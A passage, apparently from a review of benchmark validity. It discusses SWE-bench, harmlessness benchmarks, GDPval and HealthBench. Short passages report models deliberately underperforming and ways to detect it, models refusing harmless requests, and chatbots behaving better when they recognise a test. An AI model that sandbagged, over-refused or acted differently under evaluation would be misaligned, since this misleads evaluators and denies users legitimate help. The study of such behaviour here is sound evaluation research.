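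Two of the benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, reward refusing harmful requests and ranked the models in nearly the same order. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look suspicious, and its results correlated negatively with theirs. Averaging all three benchmarks would count strictness twice in a model's favor and once against it. The researchers named the three groups by looking at the items, so the names need more support than the grouping does.

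The method also allows shorter tests. Three fixed tests of 25 items each recovered the three abilities to within about 5% of a standard deviation, using less than 2% of the items. This is good evidence for the generalisation link, since a different selection of items would give much the same result. It can't correct problems with scoring or extrapolation, because a short test that reproduces the full score also reproduces its faults.

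Item response theory can sometimes show that a score is misleading by identifying unusual answer patterns. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones may be underperforming on purpose. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues prompted models to do badly on selected kinds of items, this check caught 90% of those runs and wrongly flagged 10% of honest ones. It worked less well when models did worse on all kinds of items, because they looked like ordinary weaker models. Models trained to hide their abilities would probably be harder to catch than prompted ones.

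### How much a claim needs

Many claims don't require a theory of abilities. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start from the claim and ask whether it concerns something observable, which they call a criterion, or a construct. If it concerns a criterion, they ask whether the evaluation measured that criterion or a different one. A claim needs more evidence the further it is from what was measured.

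Their main example is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions written by experts. A high score can support three increasingly ambitious claims:

- The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. This needs evidence that GPQA covers those subjects well and that the result holds for other questions and formats.
- The model can answer scientific questions in general. Here the developer also has to show that GPQA scores predict another accepted measure, such as results on real graduate exams.
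- The model has a general ability to reason. That requires evidence about the construct, including evidence that GPQA doesn't mainly measure knowledge or memory.

A benchmark that fails to support the last claim may still support the first. Salaudeen and colleagues also want the standard of evidence to rise with the possible harm, so a claim about reasoning needs far more support in medical triage than in a puzzle game.

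For reused evaluations, it is better to choose an account of validity to suit each claim than to use one account for everything. Freiesleben's network is worth building when the claim is about a construct, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Kane's chain is enough when the claim is about an observable outcome, which the evaluator can often measure directly.

Evaluators have to disclose the limitations of the material they reuse, whichever kind of claim they make. Bean and colleagues' checklist includes this requirement, which is a sensible minimum, but naming a limitation doesn't show how widespread it is. A note that some SWE-bench tests are too strict would have been true whether the problem affected 5 tasks or 80.

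### A worked argument: "this model can resolve 60% of a project's issues unaided"

Suppose a model passes 60% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and its developer concludes that the model can resolve 60% of a project's issues unaided. This claim is about an observable outcome, so the argument for it can follow Kane's four links.

**Scoring.** The developer needs evidence that a pass means a resolved issue and a failure means an unresolved one. Studies of similar scores suggest that 8% to 11% of passing patches are wrong. The share of failing patches that are correct is much less certain, and METR's small check is compatible with anything from almost none to 19%. Putting the extremes into the correction formula gives a true resolution rate between about 53% and 63%. The 60% score is therefore reasonably accurate as an average, even though many individual verdicts are wrong.

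**Generalisation.** The 500 tasks come from only 12 projects, and nearly half are from Django, while the claim is about whichever project the reader has in mind. The margin of error would be about 4 points either way only if the tasks were a random sample of similar tasks. Suppose the model's success rate averages 60% across projects, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Then its rate would be below 45% on about one project in six, however many Django tasks the benchmark contained. The developer would need results from many more projects to know the real spread.

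Extrapolating from the benchmark to a project's other issues is the weakest step in the argument. SWE-bench includes only issues fixed by a merged change that came with tests. It leaves out issues that nobody could reproduce, that needed a decision about the project's direction, or that people tried and failed to fix. If half of a project's issues resemble the benchmark's and a model resolves 60% of those but 20% of the rest, its overall rate is 40%.

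The claim also depends on what "resolve" means. If it means producing a patch that the maintainers would merge, METR's results suggest a rate of about 35% for a model that passes 60% of the tests. Scoring errors should not be subtracted again from this figure, because METR's maintainers had already rejected patches that didn't fix the issue. The estimate comes from 2024 and 2025 models with one attempt each, and the drop may be smaller for newer models.

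The word "unaided" is also unjustified, because before the model started, people had chosen a fixable issue, removed tasks with vague descriptions, and set up an environment in which the code would run.

The developer also has to deal with other explanations for the 60%:

| Rival explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The model remembers the published fixes | Use issues from after its training data ends |
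| The tests accept incomplete work | Run all the project's tests and have maintainers review the patches |
| The benchmark's issues are easier than most | Draw issues at random from the project's own list |
| People did part of the work | Start from the original issue, with nothing prepared |

Memory is the most serious of these for SWE-bench Verified, because several leading models have reproduced details of its fixes.

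The evidence needed here depends on how the project will use the patches. At the 8% rate, a project that merged every passing patch without review would accept about 48 wrong patches in every 600. If maintainers review each patch, the project needs to know whether the model saves more time than the reviews take, which a pass rate cannot show.

The evidence supports a narrower claim. Given clear descriptions of mostly small problems in 12 well-known Python projects, and a working environment, the model writes patches that pass the selected tests 60% of the time. It may have seen some of the fixes before.

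The developer could support the original claim with a direct measurement. The project would draw 100 issues at random from those opened after the model's training data ends, give the model each one as the user wrote it, and let the maintainers decide which patches to merge. If the true merge rate were near 60%, the margin of error would be about 10 points. This would take a lot of the maintainers' time, but it would test the claim for that project without requiring a theory of what software engineering skill is.

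### A sketch for a harmlessness score

Suppose a developer sends a chatbot the prompts from a harmlessness dataset, uses a reward model trained on the same dataset to judge the replies, and reports that the chatbot is "95% harmless". This claim needs a small network as well as a chain, because harmlessness is a construct.

The network could begin with three expectations. A harmless chatbot should refuse to help with a bank robbery. It should do little harm in ordinary conversations. Its score should not depend on how often it refuses innocent requests, such as how to sharpen a kitchen knife, because refusing them makes nobody safer. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to refuse more harmless requests on OR-Bench-Hard, which suggests that refusal tests do not meet the third expectation.

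A reward model used for scoring can learn to rate any refusal highly, so a chatbot that refuses everything might score close to 100%. To rule this out, people who haven't seen the reward model's scores would have to judge a sample of the replies, including replies to harmless requests.

To argue that the results generalise, the developer needs prompts from other sources and a separate result for each kind of harm. A single average would hide the difference if a model refused dangerous requests but often made false statements.

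Extrapolating from the prompts to real use is difficult because the crowd workers who wrote them were trying to provoke a chatbot. Most users don't try to, and those who do may try harder and for longer than the crowd workers did. A chatbot may also recognise the test and behave better than usual. Replaying recent conversations would give a more realistic estimate, though OpenAI's forecasts using that method were often off by a factor of two or more.

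The decision whether to release the chatbot also depends on how serious the remaining 5% are, which the percentage does not measure. Even a perfect result would not rule out rare harms. A chatbot that gives no harmful reply to 1,000 randomly chosen prompts could still reply harmfully to 0.3% of all such prompts, or 3,000 in a million.

The developer can still say that this reward model judged 95% of the replies to these prompts acceptable. If an earlier version of the developer's model scored 90% on the same prompts, and people confirm that the new version doesn't refuse more innocent requests, that is fair evidence of improvement on this kind of request.

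## When should a reused artifact be repaired, kept for a narrower claim, or replaced?

The most obvious advantage of reuse is lower cost. Taiwan's Ministry of Examination publishes its national exam papers with the official answers. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned fifteen years of these papers into 255,854 questions on 148 subjects. Few evaluation teams could afford to write and check that many. Where the same question appeared more than once, the official answers agreed 99.91% of the time.

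Reused tasks also tend to be real. Every issue in SWE-bench, for example, is a problem that somebody had. People have often done the same tasks, so evaluators can compare a model's results with theirs. An exam that keeps its format lets evaluators follow progress over several years. Its writers had no stake in how any AI model scores, whereas AI companies now write some of the best-known evaluations and report their own models' results on them.

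### What repair can and cannot fix

Faulty scoring is often the easiest thing to repair. Huang and colleagues gave one model the same civics questions under two scoring methods. The model scored 20.8% when a program searched its free-text answers for an option letter, and 93.9% when it had to mark its final answer in a fixed format.

Very simple checks can reveal some faults. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran a do-nothing agent on τ-bench, a customer service simulation. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and beat an agent based on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counted an empty reply as a correct refusal. Zhu and colleagues turned such checks into a checklist, and applying it to the cybersecurity benchmark CVE-Bench reduced the overestimation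 of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

Removing faulty questions can change a ranking, though reports of large changes need checking. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) report in *A Measurement Science Roadmap* that about 8.8% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, are faulty. In their example, removing these questions moves DeepSeek-R1 from ninth of 11 models to second and raises its score from 80.9% to 94.6%. But removal alone could raise the score to at most 80.9 / 91.2, or 88.7%, even if the model had failed every removed question, and that would put it seventh. Something else must have changed too, perhaps the grading of the remaining questions.

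Repairing an artifact can't make it measure a part of the construct that it never covered. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that reworked versions of commonsense benchmarks mostly ranked models in the same order as the originals and were not much better at predicting performance on other tasks that need common sense. Contamination is equally hard to repair.

### How filtering changes what a test measures

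Huang and colleagues removed exam questions that referred to missing pictures. An automatic filter caught 6,113, and a later review of all 148 subjects found another 2,180 that depended on missing material, mostly pictures. Dentistry, electronics and diagnostic radiology had the most. Removing these questions was right for a text-only test, but the radiology score now covers only the part of radiology that needs no images.

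The filters also removed valid questions. Early versions of one meant to remove English-language questions deleted 18,634 medical questions because their answer options contained English terms. Wrongly removed questions are easier to find than faulty ones the filter missed, because the builders only have to check what it removed instead of rereading everything it kept.

Filters can also favour easy tasks. Reviewers find more to object to in long, open-ended tasks, so these are less likely to pass the filter. Suppose a benchmark has 600 short tasks, of which 10% are faulty, and 400 long ones, of which 50% are faulty. Removing the faulty tasks leaves 540 short and 200 long ones, so the share of long tasks falls from 40% to 27%. A model that solves 90% of short tasks and 40% of long ones would score 76% on the filtered set, compared with 70% on the original mix. Builders can correct for this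 by reporting the two groups separately or weighting them by their original shares. Filtering may be one reason the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are mostly short.

### What a narrower claim can keep

A flawed evaluation can often still separate strong models from weak ones. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models by how often they gave unsafe replies, using various combinations of benchmark and scorer. The models at the top and bottom mostly stayed there, but the ranks of seven models nearer the middle had standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.6 places, so a gap of one or two places between them is weak evidence that one is safer than the other.

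Even ranking models requires scores that are far enough apart. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) excluded 8 of its 56 benchmarks before comparing model rankings. On four of them, the models' scores were too close together, and on the other four, the ranking depended on whether models followed the required output format.

A benchmark that has become too easy to separate the best models can still detect a decline, which is what regression tests do for software. If one version of a model gets 99% of 1,000 questions right and the next gets 97%, the difference is unlikely to be chance. The questions, prompts and grader have to stay the same. Memorised answers can hide a decline, because a model may still recall a solution it can no longer work out.

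Evaluators can also use a low score to show that a model falls below a minimum, if they rule out a fault in the test. In one of Huang and colleagues' comparisons, a model came last with 58.2% because it copied the style of a placeholder in the prompt instead of answering with a normal option letter. Changing that one character in the prompt moved the model to first place, with 83.9%. Reading a sample of the failed answers would reveal this kind of problem.

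### GDPval: professionals write the tasks and judge the work

After its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. It argued that issues and pull requests come out of long exchanges between people, so the description, code and tests don't always form a self-contained task.

OpenAI had already built a benchmark of this kind for professional work in general. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and each task went through about five reviews. Each task has a request, often with files such as spreadsheets or drawings, and a professional's completed response. Others in the same occupation then compare the model's work with the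 professional's, without being told which is which. On a subset of 220 tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional 47.6% of the time.

The expert graders can reward any good solution, which avoids the main problem with tests written for one patch. They also judge style and presentation, as a client would. But two experts agreed only 71% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, about 23% of their ratings preferred GPT-5's work.

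Expert grading also takes a lot of time. OpenAI collected three attempts at each of the 220 tasks and had three people grade each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour, so grading one model takes about a year of full-time work. OpenAI therefore offers an automatic grader based on GPT-5, which agrees with experts 66% of the time. That is 5 points below the rate at which experts agree with each other, a gap equal to about a quarter of the experts' advantage over guessing. The grader agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's stronger models. Bias towards models from its own family could explain this, although experts also agreed less with each other about strong models.

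GDPval still leaves out much of professional work. Each request contains the full context, and nobody has to question a client or negotiate with a colleague. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The win rate also counts all losses equally, although experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses as potentially catastrophic.

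OpenAI chose the occupations, recruited the graders and sells some of the models it tested. A competitor's model came first, which is some evidence against simple favouritism. But OpenAI has published only 220 of the tasks, so outsiders can't check the rest.

### HealthBench: physicians write the marking scheme

*Medmarks* (2026) describes OpenAI's HealthBench as a set of 5,000 conversations, most of them synthetic, between a model and a member of the public or a health professional. Before testing, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped write 48,562 criteria, each worth positive or negative points. The model being tested writes the next reply in a conversation, and GPT-4.1 decides which criteria the reply meets.

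Suppose a reply earns 10 points for advising emergency care, earns 5 for asking when the pain began, and loses 6 for recommending an unsafe drug. A reply that advises emergency care but recommends the drug gets 4 points out of 15, or 27%.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians judged whether a reply met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, compared with about 35% if two people had guessed at random, each choosing "met" 77% of the time as the physicians did. GPT-4.1 matched the physicians about as well as they matched each other. Its F1 score, averaged over "met" and "not met", was 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 cases and got 0.707.

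These checks cover only 34 criteria that many conversations share, whereas most criteria apply to a single conversation. *MeditronFO* (2026) used a different grader, Gemma-4-31B, which was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the conversation-specific criteria, and the gap between the graders varied with the type of criterion. Agreement with physicians on the shared criteria is therefore little evidence of how accurate most of the score is. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) cites another health benchmark, WellnessBench, where changing the grader moved the pass rates of three out of four models by 9 to 22 points.

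Adding detail to the conversations might make the grading more consistent. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. But the study of people using chatbots for medical advice showed that real patients leave things out, so adding the missing details would also make the test less realistic.

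The conflict of interest remains in later versions. OpenAI selected HealthBench Professional's 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations by physicians, and *MDIA* (2026) warns about benchmarks whose provider also sells models. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) notes that OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to produce the scores it reported, so the company supplied both the test and the grader. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians set the points by hand, with no formal link to the strength of the medical evidence. *GAPS* presents a rival benchmark, but this is a fair criticism of HealthBench's total score.

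### Starting from the claim

Educational testers use evidence-centred design to build a test around its purpose. Mislevy and Haertel (2006), in *Implications of Evidence-Centered Design for Educational Testing*, treat a test as an argument from what students do in a few situations to what they can do more generally. Designers decide what they want to claim about a student, what performance would support the claim, and which tasks would produce that performance. Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *ECBD*, adapt this method for AI benchmarks. In their version, builders first state the benchmark's intended use, then describe and justify each design choice and give evidence for it.

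Someone who reuses an artifact already has the tasks and has to find a claim that those tasks can support. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chatbot asks patients for missing information. An exam question about a terrible headache can't test this if it already says how suddenly the headache began, however carefully the examiners wrote it. A case in which the patient leaves out that detail would test it.

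Other researchers can check a benchmark's design much better if they can see how each model did on each question. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, present OpenEval, a public repository of more than 225,000 questions from 64 datasets, with over 8 million responses. They used such data to examine a deduction test in which models work out which animal another animal fears. The questions fell into three groups according to which models got them right, and the groups largely matched the correct answer, such as "wolf" or "mouse". The models therefore differed partly in which animals they tended to name, which can't be seen from an average score.

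Publishing questions also makes contamination more likely. Jiang and colleagues reply that open data helps more people detect contamination, but detecting it doesn't make the test clean again. For important decisions, it would be safer to keep the current questions private and release the full results once those questions are retired.

### Do purpose-built evaluations give different results?

Huang and colleagues compared a test reused from national exams with a new one on the same models. The new test has 1,696 questions about everyday life in Taiwan, such as food and transport rules, which the exams never cover. Across 107 models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. A high correlation is to be expected, because both tests use four-option questions about facts and the models vary widely in strength. Still, the new test added little for anyone who only wanted to rank these models.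 The new test also aged quickly. They chose questions on which seven models scored between 47% and 75%, but within six weeks newer models had exceeded that range, and the best now scores 91.6%.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared GDPval and three other benchmarks of professional or multi-step work with eight more general ones, using 96 versions and settings of recent models. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the four work benchmarks did not form a separate factor, though three factors predicted their scores slightly better than a single overall factor. Some of the general benchmarks were also written for AI, so the study doesn't cleanly compare reused tests with purpose-built ones.

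Neither study shows that the old and new tests support the same conclusions about how good a model is. A model can rank first on both an exam and GDPval while answering 97% of the exam questions correctly and matching professionals on fewer than half of the GDPval tasks. The case for replacing the old test is therefore strongest when someone needs to know whether a model meets a standard, and weakest when they only need a rough ranking.

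### Choosing between the options

The right choice depends on what is wrong with the artifact and on how much harm a mistaken decision could do.

| Main problem | If a mistake is cheap | If a mistake is costly |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty questions or grading | Repair the faults found | Repair, then have people check samples of both passes and failures |
| Part of the ability is missing | Claim only what the test covers | Test the missing part directly |
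| Models have seen the answers | Keep it as a rough check for decline | Replace it with unseen tasks |
| Nearly every model scores high | Keep it as a minimum requirement | Replace it with harder or more realistic tasks |
| Labels come from another policy or group | Report agreement with that policy or group | Collect new labels under the policy that matters |

Evaluators must also consider which kind of error would do more harm. A company that wants to merge a model's code without review should worry most about tests that pass wrong patches. If evaluators use the same tests to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, the greater risk is tests that fail correct patches, because they make the model look less capable than it is.

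A small pilot can help show whether an artifact is worth replacing. With 50 new tasks drawn from the intended use, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. A pilot of that size can't reliably detect a small difference from the old score, but it can detect one as large as the gap in the medical-advice study between models working alone and people using them. If the pilot finds no large gap, a researcher comparing training methods can reasonably keep the old evaluation. A company deciding whether to let a model advise patients needs a larger test, and somebody other than the developer should choose the tasks and check the grading.
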